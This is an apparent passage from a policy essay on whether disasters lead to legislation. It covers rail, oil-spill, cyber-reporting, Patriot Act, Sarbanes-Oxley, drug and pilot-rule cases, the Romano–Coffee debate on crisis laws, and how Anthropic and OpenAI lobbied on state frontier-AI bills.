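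In July 2025 President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first major federal law on crypto. It requires issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a constant value, usually one dollar, to back them fully with safe assets. The House passed a broader bill on crypto markets, the CLARITY Act, the same week. In January 2026 the Senate Banking Committee postponed its work on crypto markets after Coinbase withdrew its support, partly over limits on the rewards companies could pay stablecoin holders. Later that month the Senate Agriculture Committee, now chaired by Boozman, who had cosponsored the bill FTX wanted, approved its own bill by one vote, along party lines.

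The idea of giving the CFTC this job therefore survived for years after the downfall of its most famous supporter. The disaster probably doesn't explain that, since the bills moved only after the industry had found new money and, in 2025, a friendly president. This sequence counts against the claim that those who engage early get more. FTX started lobbying before the disaster and got nothing, while Fairshake's backers did most of their political spending afterwards, and by 2026 one of them could hold up a committee by changing its position. The comparison is imperfect because some of those backers also had lobbyists before 2022, but money and a favourable election seem to have mattered more than an early start.

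The bank rescue of 2008 shows that companies at fault don't always lose. The banks had made or bought the bad loans, but Congress rescued them within three weeks of Lehman's failure. Legislators who were angry with the banks still needed them to stay open, because their constituents' wages and mortgages went through them. By contrast, hardly anyone outside crypto needed FTX. If an AI company causes a disaster, its years of briefings may help it less than the number of hospitals, banks and government offices that can't work without its models.

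## Disasters that produced no law, and ready proposals that passed elsewhere

In 2008 President Bush signed a major rail safety law less than five weeks after a train crash in Los Angeles. Congress has not passed a rail safety law in response to the February 2023 freight train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, nearly four years later. A list of laws that followed disasters would include the 2008 law but leave out East Palestine.

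### Two rail accidents

On 12 September 2008 the driver of a commuter train in Chatsworth, a district of Los Angeles, was sending text messages and passed a red signal. The train hit a freight train head-on, and 25 people died. Positive train control, a system that automatically brakes a train if the driver misses a signal or goes too fast, would probably have prevented the crash. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) had wanted something like it since a collision in Connecticut in 1969. The Rail Safety Improvement Act, signed on 16 October 2008, required the system by the end of 2015 on main lines that carry passengers or certain dangerous chemicals.

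The House passed a rail safety bill in October 2007, and the Senate passed its own version on 1 August 2008, six weeks before the crash, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Railroad Safety Programs* (2008). Both bills set a deadline for train control. After the Senate vote, union officials told Progressive Railroading, a trade magazine, that the Senate bill was "poised to become law later this year". This order of events suggests that the crash mattered less than LP Gas' *Rail safety legislation is enacted* (2009) implies when, citing the Associated Press, it calls the law a "response" to the crash.

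News coverage of the crash's 25 deaths may still have kept the bill from being delayed until the next Congress. The two chambers had to agree on one text in the last weeks before an election, during the financial crisis. The Senate approved the final version on 1 October, the same day it passed the bank rescue.

The railways' trade group called 2015 "an aggressive deadline", according to *President Signs Railroad Safety Improvement Act Into Law* (2008). Most railways weren't ready in 2015, and they warned that they would stop carrying passengers and hazardous chemicals if the deadline stood. That October Congress gave them until the end of 2018, with up to two more years for those that had made enough progress. Five months earlier, a speeding train had derailed in Philadelphia and killed eight people, an accident that the system the law required would have prevented. The railways had some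 real excuses, including trouble getting radio frequencies and permission for thousands of antennas. Like the banks in 2008, they also had the advantage that the economy couldn't do without them. They finished the work in December 2020, twelve years after the law passed.

Nobody died in the East Palestine derailment. According to Progressive Railroading's *Rail safety a top concern at House subcommittee hearing*, a wheel bearing overheated and 38 cars derailed, 11 of them carrying hazardous materials. Days later, officials had the chemicals in five tank cars burned off, which sent a dark cloud over the town. Ohio's two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, introduced the Railway Safety Act within four weeks of the derailment. The bill cleared the Senate Commerce Committee on 10 May 2023, according to the committee's *Cantwell, Husted, Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan Railway Safety Act*.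 It never reached a vote in the full Senate and expired at the end of that Congress.

Senators from both parties tried again in February 2026. Their new bill would add safety checks and require two crew members on a train, Spence (2026) reported in *Congress makes big push to improve rail safety*. President Trump endorsed it in May, and a House committee added it to a five-year transport bill that its supporters considered certain to pass. The railways' trade group attacked the addition, arguing that some provisions had little to do with the cause of the derailment, according to FreightWaves' *AAR slams "hypocrisy" as Trump-backed rail safety measure is included*.

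The transport bill then stalled, partly over how to pay for roads. In July the transport secretary asked senators to attach the rail provisions to any short extension of existing programmes instead. Shelley Moore Capito, who chairs one of the committees responsible, was inclined to oppose this, according to Ogozalek and Marquette (2026), in *Capito throws cold water on adding rail safety language*. The full House never voted on the bill, according to Davis (2026), in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, written for an advocacy group that dislikes the bill for other reasons. Rick Larsen, who will chair the House transport committee from January, wants to start from the same text next year. The rail provisions may still become law, at least four years after the accident.

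The two accidents differed in several ways that could explain the outcomes. Chatsworth killed 25 people, and a higher death toll probably prompts more legislators to act, as it did with state gun bills after mass shootings. But the Exxon Valdez wreck killed nobody and still led to a law. How far legislation had advanced before each accident seems more important. In 2008 both chambers had already passed versions of a bill and only had to reconcile them. In 2023 the sponsors had to start with a new bill, and the next big transport bill was three years away.

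The railways also had more reason to fight the later bill. Automatic braking was expensive, but they could hope it would let them run trains with one driver, and some later argued for doing so. The later bill would have prevented this by requiring two crew members. In 2023 its opponents could also say that Congress was acting before the facts were known, because the NTSB didn't finish its investigation until June 2024. After Chatsworth, the cause was obvious within days, and investigators had been recommending automatic braking for decades.

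### Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. It was a larger disaster than the Exxon Valdez spill by almost any measure. Representative Nick Rahall had already introduced a bill, in September 2009, to reorganise the agency that both issued offshore oil leases and policed drilling safety. After the explosion, House Democrats added standards for well equipment and a provision to remove the $75 million limit on what a company could owe for economic damage from a spill. The House passed the bill on 30 July by 209 to 193.

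The Senate never voted on the House bill. Senate leaders wrote their own bill and withdrew it in early August because they didn't have the votes. The main dispute was over liability. Senators from oil states, including some Democrats, argued that only the largest companies could afford to drill if damages had no limit. The Gulf states had suffered most from the spill, but many people there worked in the oil industry and wanted drilling to resume. Republicans won the House that November, and the House bill expired.

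That explanation is incomplete, because Alaska also depended on oil in 1989. The difference may be that the Oil Pollution Act was in force by 2010. It required BP, which was drilling the well, to pay for the clean-up, and that June BP agreed to set aside $20 billion for claims. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the fallback (the law that would remain if the new bill failed) was better than it had been in 1989, so legislators who disliked parts of the bill had less to lose by rejecting it.

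Congress did pass one law because of the spill. In 2012 it used a provision attached to a highway bill to send most of the water-pollution fines to the Gulf states, where few people would object to receiving the money.

The safety reforms after Deepwater Horizon came from the executive branch. The interior secretary broke up the old agency by order. In October 2010 the government required offshore operators to have a formal safety management system, using a standard the industry had written before the explosion. The standard came from the American Petroleum Institute, the oil companies' main trade group. The government had proposed making part of it mandatory in June 2009, and after the explosion it made the whole standard mandatory. Stricter rules on controlling wells followed in 2016. The first Trump administration loosened them in 2019, and the Biden administration restored some of them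 in 2023.

The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon spill wanted oil companies to inspect one another, as nuclear companies do through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It warned that the American Petroleum Institute shouldn't run the new body, because that institute's job was to lobby. But in 2011 the companies set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside the American Petroleum Institute.

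### The cyber incident reporting law of 2022

In 2018 Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission to work out how to defend the United States against serious cyberattacks. Four of its members were sitting legislators, who could introduce its proposals in Congress and vote for them. In March 2020 the commission published more than 80 recommendations, including a law requiring companies that run critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. Its staff also drafted bills.

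Nine months later, a security company discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to SolarWinds software. Several federal agencies had installed the update. US officials linked the hackers to Russian intelligence. The security company announced the breach voluntarily, and legislators pointed out that no law had required it to tell the government. In May 2021, another cyberattack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the East Coast.

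gabsherm writes that the 2022 reporting law drew heavily on the commission's work, and that the government carried out roughly 80 percent of the recommendations within five years. Much of that success had little to do with SolarWinds. Congress put about 25 of the recommendations into the annual defence bill, and both chambers had approved the bill by 11 December 2020, two days before the breach became public. The commission's members were good at getting proposals into law with or without a disaster.

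The reporting law was harder to pass. One Senate bill of 2021 would have given companies 24 hours to report an attack, but business groups wanted 72 hours and got it. The sponsors failed to get their text into the defence bill that December. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made legislators fear attacks on American infrastructure, and the Senate passed the text within a week. President Biden signed it on 15 March as part of a spending law, 15 months after SolarWinds. In that time, companies had negotiated the details and two more shocks had revived interest.

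The statute requires a report within 72 hours of a serious incident, and within 24 hours of a ransom payment. It left the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to decide which companies and incidents it covers. In April 2024 the agency proposed a rule that would apply to an estimated 316,244 organisations, according to PwC's *Cyber reporting for critical infrastructure* (2026). Many commenters asked for a narrower rule that required less work and fitted better with reports they already had to file. CISA missed its deadline of October 2025. Officials said they would rework the process after an industry "backlash" (The Record, *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away*). A lapse in funding for CISA's parent department then delayed a new round of public meetings from March to June 2026.

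CISA sent a final version of its cyber incident reporting rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still there on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA. The text of the final rule isn't public, but companies can still ask for meetings about it. The law firm Wiley advised clients to ask quickly and suggested they raise the rule's scope, deadlines and cost (*Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*).

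This is the nearest model for a law that would make AI companies report serious failures. Legislators can easily copy the 72-hour deadline, but the disputes since 2022 have been about who must report and what counts as an incident, and those questions are at least as hard to settle for AI. If Congress passed a similar AI law in January 2027 and the rulemaking went at the same pace, companies would still have no duty to report in August 2031. An AI rule might go faster, since a few frontier developers are much easier to define than 316,244 organisations in 16 sectors. Congress could also avoid the delay by putting the definitions in the statute, though companies would then fight over them during the legislative process.

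### The USA PATRIOT Act

President Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. According to gabsherm, surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support became its backbone. Several parts of the Act do have a clear earlier history:

- **Internet records.** Police could already get an order to record the numbers a phone dialled, which was much easier to obtain than a warrant to listen. In 2000 the Clinton administration proposed extending these orders to internet traffic and making one order valid nationwide. The Patriot Act did both.
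- **Roving wiretaps.** These follow a person from phone to phone. After the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168 people in 1995, the administration asked Congress to make them easier to get in criminal cases. Congress left this out of its 1996 antiterrorism law and agreed to it in 1998. The Patriot Act extended roving wiretaps to foreign intelligence cases.
- **Money laundering.** A House committee approved new powers against suspect foreign banks in 2000 by a large majority, but the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Phil Gramm, blocked them. They became part of the Act's long section on banks.

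The Senate voted for a version of the internet provision on 13 September, two days after the attacks. Acting that quickly would have been nearly impossible without existing text. Some proposals were new, including the Justice Department's request for power to detain foreigners suspected of terrorism indefinitely without charge. Congress generally limited such detention to seven days, after which the government had to charge the detainees or start deportation.

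The roving wiretap proposals are close to a natural experiment. Officials asked for broader powers after both the Oklahoma City bombing and the September 11 attacks, and civil liberties groups objected both times. In 1996 the groups had allies among conservatives who distrusted federal agents, and Congress took a year to act. In 2001 more than 150 organisations signed a joint statement urging caution, with little effect. The September 11 attacks had killed almost 3,000 people, and many legislators feared another attack.

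Control over which text reached the House floor mattered as well as the draft itself. In early October the House Judiciary Committee voted 36 to 0, with support from both parties, for a version with tighter limits than the administration wanted. House leaders replaced it overnight with a text closer to the Senate's, which the House passed the same day. On 24 October the House passed the final bill under suspension of the rules, which barred members from amending it.

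Critics persuaded Congress to set many of the Patriot Act's surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent in 2006. In 2015 it ended the bulk collection of phone records, which the government had justified under the Act. In 2020 it let the authority for roving wiretaps in intelligence cases lapse.

### The five cases together

| Disaster | Proposal ready beforehand | Organised opponents | New safety or security law | Later weakened or delayed |
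|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, 2001 | Yes, in large part | Yes, but weak | Yes, after 45 days | Partly, from 2015 |
| Chatsworth, 2008 | Yes, in bills both chambers had passed | Mainly over the deadline | Yes, after 34 days | Yes, by three to five years |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Partly | Yes | No, only agency rules | Some rules, in 2019 |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Yes | Mainly over details | Yes, after 15 months | Yes, rule still unfinished |
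| East Palestine, 2023 | Partly | Yes | Not by early December 2026 | No law to weaken |

The table makes it hard to separate the effect of preparation from the effect of opposition. The three cases with the most finished proposals are the three that led to laws, which seems to support preparation, but they are also the three in which opponents were weak or mostly argued about details. Opponents may be the reason a proposal never gets finished. If each of the four differences between the rail accidents is a yes or no, there are sixteen possible combinations, and five disasters can cover at most five.

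theoptionspace has the same difficulty with international agreements. The essay proposes five conditions that help a disaster lead to a treaty, including an existing institution and an available solution, and draws them from a handful of well-known cases. One of those cases does suggest that opposition isn't fixed. Chemical companies resisted limits on ozone-destroying gases for a decade, until DuPont had profitable substitutes and began to support regulation.

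Deepwater Horizon shows that a deadly disaster doesn't guarantee a law, even when a bill has passed one chamber. The 2026 rail bill stalled despite having sponsors from both parties, the president's support and a place in a large transport bill. A few such cases are enough to disprove a claim that preparation always works, but five can't show how often it does, particularly when they are famous enough to have left a long record.

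The table also depends on judgement. Chatsworth should not count as a disaster that caused a law if the rail bill would have passed in 2008 anyway, and Deepwater Horizon would move into the successes if the 2012 law on fines is counted. Either change would noticeably alter a table of only five cases. A fairer test would start from a complete list, such as every rail accident the NTSB has investigated since 1967, and record which proposals existed the day before each accident and what Congress did in the two years after it.

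## Whether laws passed after a crisis turn out worse

A law passed after a disaster may be a bad one, and people on both sides of regulatory disputes give this as a reason to act early. Anthropic, for example, has warned that delay could lead to rushed and badly designed AI rules. Scholars have argued about the claim mainly in finance, where Roberta Romano and John Coffee debated it for years.

### Romano's "Iron Law"

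Romano argues that legislators who want to be re-elected feel they have to do something after a crisis, so they act before anyone knows what caused it. In *The Crisis-Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, she compares important banking laws passed after crises with those passed at other times. Congress often passed the crisis laws without a hearing on the bill, and House leaders often restricted amendments. The other laws typically reached the House floor under open rules or by unanimous agreement.

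Legislators in a hurry also usually rely on text written for some other problem. Romano, in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, gives the example of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting frauds at large companies. Its drafters took a provision on internal controls, the procedures a company uses to prevent theft and errors, from a 1991 banking law. Nobody analysed whether it suited companies of every size. Kingdon describes this kind of process as preparation, but Romano sees it as the source of the trouble.

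Romano concludes that the remedies in laws passed after a crisis tend to miss its cause. Sarbanes-Oxley required audit committees to consist of independent directors. In *Quack Corporate Governance*, Romano (2005) found only four studies of whether the make-up of these committees affected a company's performance, and none of them found that independence helped. She also criticizes the Dodd-Frank Act for doing nothing about Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed mortgage companies that she places at the centre of the 2008 crisis.

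The mistakes then last, because a repeal has to get past both chambers and the president. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from the most expensive part of Sarbanes-Oxley, and decades to repeal the 1933 separation of commercial and investment banking.

Romano has better evidence that crisis laws are rushed and recycle old text than that they turn out worse. Hearings and amendments probably improve a bill, but counting them doesn't measure how well the law works. Her own example of the Basel II capital rules also weakens her case. Banking regulators from the leading economies began work on them in 1998 and approved them in 2004, without the pressure of a crisis in their own banks. Yet Romano thinks the Basel rules helped cause the 2008 crisis by encouraging banks everywhere to hold mortgage assets. Her explanation is that finance changes too fast for anyone to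 regulate with confidence. If so, legislatures might not write much better laws when there is no crisis.

Her remedy is for a law passed in a crisis to expire after five or six years unless Congress votes to keep it. Before the vote, a panel of independent experts would judge the law against criteria written into the statute, and a timetable would stop committees from shelving the panel's recommendation.

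### Coffee's reply

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), Coffee accepts that laws passed hastily after a crisis are often flawed, but argues that the realistic alternative is usually no law rather than a better one. Applying Olson's logic, he says that scattered investors lose to the financial industry until a crisis lets ambitious politicians organise them.

When attention to a crisis fades, agencies write weaker rules, enforcement slackens, and Congress eventually cuts the law back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (2018), he notes that Dodd-Frank required regulators to limit bankers' incentive pay, but eight years later they had drafted rules and adopted none. He also admits that it is hard to know when a cut has gone too far. He thinks Dodd-Frank's threshold for strict supervision, $50 billion in bank assets,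 was probably too low, but that the $250 billion threshold Congress set in 2018 may be too high.

Coffee argues that putting an expiry date on a law passed after a crisis would give the industry another chance to win just when the public had stopped paying attention. By Romano's account, he also thinks agencies usually repair the worst flaws without an expiry date. Romano replies that his position is inconsistent, since agencies too weak to resist the industry would be poor judges of which provisions to relax. She adds that unions, pension funds and plaintiffs' lawyers lobby in ordinary years too, and that companies often disagree with one another.

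In the worked example based on Romer and Rosenthal's model, the law stood at 10 on the scale of strictness before the disaster. Suppose Congress then passes a law at 50, and a few years later the median legislator again wants only 20. Without an expiry date, a committee chair who likes the law can keep it at 50 by doing nothing. With an expiry date, doing nothing returns the law to 10, and the strictest replacement that can pass is 30, which is 20 points below the law its supporters had. But if the median legislator still wants 50, anything up to 90 can pass, and the supporters lose nothing. The dispute over expiry dates is therefore largely about why legislators come to want a weaker law. They may have learned that the law does little good, or they may just have stopped thinking about the danger.

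### What Sarbanes-Oxley cost and achieved

Enron, an energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding its debts. WorldCom, a telephone company with a larger accounting fraud, followed in July 2002. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that month, with three votes against it in the House and none in the Senate. The Act set up a board to inspect auditors. Section 404 requires managers to report each year on their company's internal controls, and 404(b) requires an outside auditor to check the report. A company may keep weak controls if it discloses them.

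The cost of section 404 has been easier to study than the benefit. All but the last of these estimates come from *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies. The last is from GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025).

| Companies | What researchers estimated | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fortune 1000, first year | All section 404 compliance | $5.9 million on average |
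| Small companies near the exemption line, 2004 | Rise in audit fees | $528,000, or 86% |
| Respondents to an official survey, 2008–09 | All section 404 compliance | $1.2 million on average |
| Worth under $10 billion, 2012 | Auditor's check only | $350,000 on average |
| Newly subject to the auditor's check, 2019–23 | Rise in audit fees | $219,000, or 13%, at the median |

The rows cover different companies and different costs, so they don't form a trend. In surveys that repeated the same questions, costs fell by 15 to 40 percent in the second year and by about another quarter after the audit board relaxed its standard in 2007.

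The 86 percent figure comes from a study by Iliev that compared companies just above and just below the exemption's threshold of $75 million in market value. Companies that close to the threshold should otherwise be similar, although other researchers found that some deliberately stayed below it. The extra fee was about 0.4 percent of the average company's market value, a heavy annual charge for a small company. Even Coffee concedes that 404(b) cost small companies too much. Exempting them may not remove every burden. Allen and Lewis-Western (2025) told Congress that the indirect costs of financial regulation may not depend on a company's size.

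Most evidence on benefits comes from surveys of companies. In a 2013 survey by GAO, 80 percent said the auditor's check had improved their controls, but only 16 percent said it helped them raise money. Coates (2025), in *Testimony of John C. Coates IV*, gave Congress the first figure and left out the second. In the 2008–09 survey, only 19 percent of companies thought the benefits of section 404 exceeded the costs, and another 20 percent thought they were about equal. But managers bear the costs directly, while much of any benefit goes to investors who avoid a fraud.

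Corrections to published accounts rose after the Act and then fell, which is consistent with auditors first finding old errors and companies then making fewer new ones. In GAO's sample of 100 corrections from 2022 and 2023, 73 percent of the exempt companies admitted to weak controls, compared with 59 percent of the others. With so few companies, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven.

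Critics also blamed the Act for a fall in the number of companies going public, but listings by small companies had dropped in 2001, before the Act, and did not recover once Congress exempted small companies. More small companies also left the stock market after 2002, but there was a similar trend in Britain, which did not have the Act. Coates and Srinivasan, who are more sympathetic to the Act than Romano is, conclude that it is not yet possible to tell from the research whether it did more good than harm.

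Both sides could cite the Act's later history as support. On 19 May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed ending the auditor's check for about 80 percent of public companies, according to Foley's *SEC Proposes Reforms to Filer Status Categories and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*. The manufacturers' lobby had asked for this kind of relief a month earlier, according to its *SEC Proposes Significant Relief for Small and Mid-Size Companies*. This looks like Coffee's cycle, though it took 24 years. But the exempted companies would account for only 6.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework and Related Disclosure*, so the check would still cover most of what investors hold.

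### New drugs after 1962

The best-known estimate of harm from a law passed after a disaster concerns the 1962 drug amendments, which made companies prove that new drugs worked. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman used the growth of the drug market before 1962 to predict that about 40 new drugs a year would have appeared without the law. The actual number was about 16 a year.

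Peltzman tested whether the drop in new drugs meant fewer useless ones, using experts' ratings and how well sales of new drugs held up. He found that few drugs had been worthless before 1962 and that quality had hardly improved since. He estimated that patients' net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending.

His prediction depends on the old trend continuing, which there are reasons to doubt. Introductions of new drugs peaked in 1959 and were already falling when Congress acted. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978) compared the United States with Britain, which then had no such efficacy rule. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. If the British decline shows what would have happened anyway, the American law roughly halved the productivity of research. That would still be a large effect,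 but much of the fall would have had other causes. The comparison is imperfect because Britain had also tightened its safety checks after thalidomide.

Daniel Carpenter, in *Reputation and Power* (2010), adds that FDA officials were already considering whether drugs worked before 1962, which makes before-and-after comparisons less clear. Peltzman's finding on quality is also hard to reconcile with the FDA's review of older drugs. By 1984 the agency had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many were mixtures or copies rather than the new chemicals Peltzman counted, but doctors had gone on prescribing them for years, which suggests that sales are a poor guide to whether a drug works.

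### The 1,500-hour rule for pilots

On 12 February 2009 a Colgan Air turboprop stalled and crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people aboard and one on the ground. The NTSB found that the captain had pulled the nose up in response to a stall warning, when he should have lowered it. It also criticised the airline's procedures and how the crew monitored their speed.

In August 2010 Congress passed a law that required airline co-pilots to have the same licence as captains, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Until then a co-pilot could start with about 250. Colgan's captain had about 3,400 hours and the co-pilot about 2,200, so both would have met the new standard on the day of the crash. Supporters of the rule can answer that the airline had hired the captain when he had only about 600. But the NTSB had not recommended a minimum number of hours, and Congress took the figure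 from an existing licence, much as Romano would expect.

Other parts of the same law were more relevant to the accident. They led to new training on stalls, stricter limits on pilots' working hours, and a database of pilots' training records. The captain had failed several flight tests, including some that Colgan didn't know about. But the FAA did not finish the database rule until 2021. In 2019 a cargo plane crashed in Texas after an error by its co-pilot, who had about 5,000 flight hours and had concealed his training failures. The NTSB listed the delay to the database among the contributing factors, so the harm from that delay is more obvious than any harm from passing the law quickly.

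US passenger airlines had no crash with mass casualties between Colgan and January 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington. The rule, which supporters credit for this record, took effect only in August 2013, after four and a half years without such a crash. The FAA's own analysis found no measurable link between the 1,500-hour requirement and accidents.

The 2015 Pilot Source Study compared recruits hired by regional airlines before and after the change. Those hired later had more flight hours but needed more extra training and were less likely to complete it. Airlines were also hiring faster by then and may have accepted weaker applicants. Most of the researchers came from universities that train pilots, which benefit when classroom study counts in place of hours.

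The rule's effect on the supply of pilots is somewhat clearer. GAO reported in 2014 that 11 of 12 regional airlines had trouble finding new co-pilots, though it found mixed evidence of a general shortage. Starting pay had often been little more than $20,000 a year, low enough that airlines could attract more people by raising it, and by 2022 several had more than tripled it. The main pilots' union strongly supports the rule. Safety may well be its reason, but the rule also limits competition for its members' jobs, the kind of benefit Stigler argued that groups seek from regulation. Congress kept the requirement when it renewed the FAA's powers in 2024.

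### Why a fair comparison is so difficult

All three laws have identifiable drawbacks and uncertain benefits, but that doesn't prove they are worse than laws passed in calmer times. A fair test would compare each with a similar law on the same subject that no disaster had prompted, and such a law rarely exists. Laws that follow disasters also tend to deal with larger problems, so they might have greater drawbacks however carefully Congress wrote them.

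The harm a law prevents is hard to detect, even when the law works. Suppose, as an invented example, that without the 1,500-hour rule there would be one major airline crash every five years on average, and that the rule halves that rate. The chance of having no such crash in the eleven and a half years from August 2013 would be about 10 percent without the rule and 32 percent with it. A crash-free record over that time would therefore be only weak evidence that the rule worked, even though it had halved the crash rate.

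Laws passed in calm times can go wrong. The 2018 law that expanded Boeing's role in certifying its own aircraft followed years of discussion, and Congress repealed parts of it two years later. In December 2000 Congress exempted most privately traded derivatives from regulation, including the contracts that nearly destroyed the insurer AIG in 2008. Some laws passed in a crisis have also worked well. Congress created federal deposit insurance during the banking crisis of 1933, after members had introduced some 150 similar bills over half a century. The insurance largely ended runs by ordinary depositors. These cases are selected too, but they show that crisis laws are not always worse.

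### Expiry dates, staged powers and inquiries

American states have the most experience with expiry dates. Romano reports that 35 legislatures adopted them for government agencies in the late 1970s. The resulting reviews closed some agencies, though no major ones, and qualitative studies found them successful on balance. Several states abandoned the expiry dates because their part-time legislators had no time for the reviews. Congress created the Commodity Futures Trading Commission with an expiry date and has kept it in operation ever since.

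The federal ban on assault weapons is a harder case for Romano. Congress passed it in 1994, after several mass shootings, with a ten-year limit and a requirement for a study of its effects. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to renew it, as an amendment to another bill, but that bill failed and the ban expired in September. The criminologist Christopher Koper, who evaluated the ban for the Justice Department, found that any effect on gun violence was probably small and perhaps too small to measure, so his review, though done on time, couldn't settle whether Congress should keep the ban.

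Romano proposes a timetable to deal with committees that refuse to act, and limits on debate so that a minority couldn't block renewal. Without such rules, an expiry date favours whoever can more easily stop a bill. Yet Congress made most of the Patriot Act's temporary surveillance powers permanent. Legislators may find it easier to renew powers that the government is already using than restrictions that an organised industry or lobby wants to end.

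Staged powers start small or take effect gradually. The bank rescue released its $700 billion in parts, which gave Congress a chance to object before the Treasury had all of it. Phasing in a rule can also produce evidence. Iliev could study section 404 only because small companies didn't yet have to comply. Romano would go further and have agencies test rules on some firms before extending them to all. The Securities and Exchange Commission did roughly this from 2005, when it suspended a restriction on short selling (betting that a share will fall) for about a thousand stocks. It saw little harm and abolished the restriction in July 2007. After the financial crisis began, critics demanded the restriction back, and the commission adopted a milder version in 2010. But each delay in a staged law gives opponents more time, as the railways showed with automatic braking.

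An independent inquiry can correct a mistaken diagnosis if it reports in time. Senate hearings on Wall Street began in 1932, and *The political economy of Dodd-Frank* credits them with shaping the securities laws of 1933 and 1934. The official commission on the 2008 crisis did not publish its findings until January 2011, six months after Obama signed Dodd-Frank. Finishing before the law passes isn't enough, however. The NTSB finished its report on the Colgan crash in February 2010, six months before Congress passed the 1,500-hour rule, but the House had already voted for the rule the previous October.

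## How companies and advocates have prepared for an AI disaster

In October 2024 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, made an argument close to Romano's. It urged governments to regulate frontier AI within eighteen months. If they waited, it warned, they might react to a disaster with badly designed rules that held back useful work without preventing harm. Anthropic wanted narrow, simple rules, and it wanted companies to publish their safety policies. It had published its own a year earlier, so a law like that would have required few changes from it.

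This argument for passing a law early relies on the claim that laws passed in a crisis turn out worse, and the evidence for that claim is weak. Anthropic also stood to gain from an early law. In the worked example based on Romer and Rosenthal's model, passing a modest law beforehand lowered the strictest law possible after a disaster from 90 to 70. The argument could still be right, because the same early law might suit both the public and the company. The eighteen months ended in April 2026 without a federal law, but California and New York had passed their own by then.

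### What companies wanted from the state bills

California's legislature passed the first of these bills, SB 1047, in August 2024. It would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that Congress should handle the subject. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most enforcement that would apply before any harm occurred, and instead to hold companies responsible for harm that did occur. After legislators made many of the changes Anthropic wanted, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

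A year later Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, but fines are at most $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act followed in December 2025. Its first version would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had it rewritten to resemble California's law. Illinois's SB 315 goes further than either by requiring independent audits.

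In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, accuses OpenAI of working to weaken both California bills and of pressing Hochul to weaken New York's. Calvin is an opponent of OpenAI and has a grievance against it, because the company subpoenaed him over his work on SB 53. But Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, told the same reporter that the company had been particularly successful with the two governors. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one group had engineered the governor's decisions.

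Calvin had expected OpenAI to oppose the audits in Illinois and was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed the bill. An audit lets an outsider check whether a company does what its published plan promises, so OpenAI accepted a real obligation. By June 2026 it supported all three surviving laws and bills, according to its policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026). A company that wanted no regulation would have had little reason to do that, although OpenAI may have concluded by then that some regulation was coming anyway. Lehane said that the large Democratic states would regulate AI and that the question was what kind of rules they would pass.

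### Reverse federalism

OpenAI's approach, which Lehane calls "reverse federalism", was to persuade several large states to pass matching laws. These would work as a national standard even if Congress did nothing, and Congress could later adopt the same rules as federal law and displace the state versions. Companies that dislike differing state laws normally ask Congress to override them, but technology companies had spent nearly a year doing so and Congress had refused. OpenAI supports preempting state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal law is in place.

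The strategy has a precedent in data privacy, where industry lobbyists got many states to pass nearly identical laws. Privacy campaigners disliked those laws, particularly for stopping people from suing. Lehane told Politico that OpenAI was asking for stronger rules this time. The precedent is incomplete because Congress never passed a federal privacy law.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026) writes that the matching laws should require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits, which only Illinois had adopted. Lehane also wants states to leave national security risks and highly technical reviews to federal experts. Federal testing would probably be more competent, but Congress had not yet made it compulsory, so a state that took this advice would be relying on a mandatory federal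 system that did not yet exist.

Anthropic and OpenAI both say they want a federal standard for AI, but they have differed on preemption, mainly over what should happen until that standard exists. In 2025 Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The ban would have removed the states' rules without replacing them with federal ones. An executive order of December 2025 tried to discourage state AI laws, but an executive order generally can't preempt them without an act of Congress.

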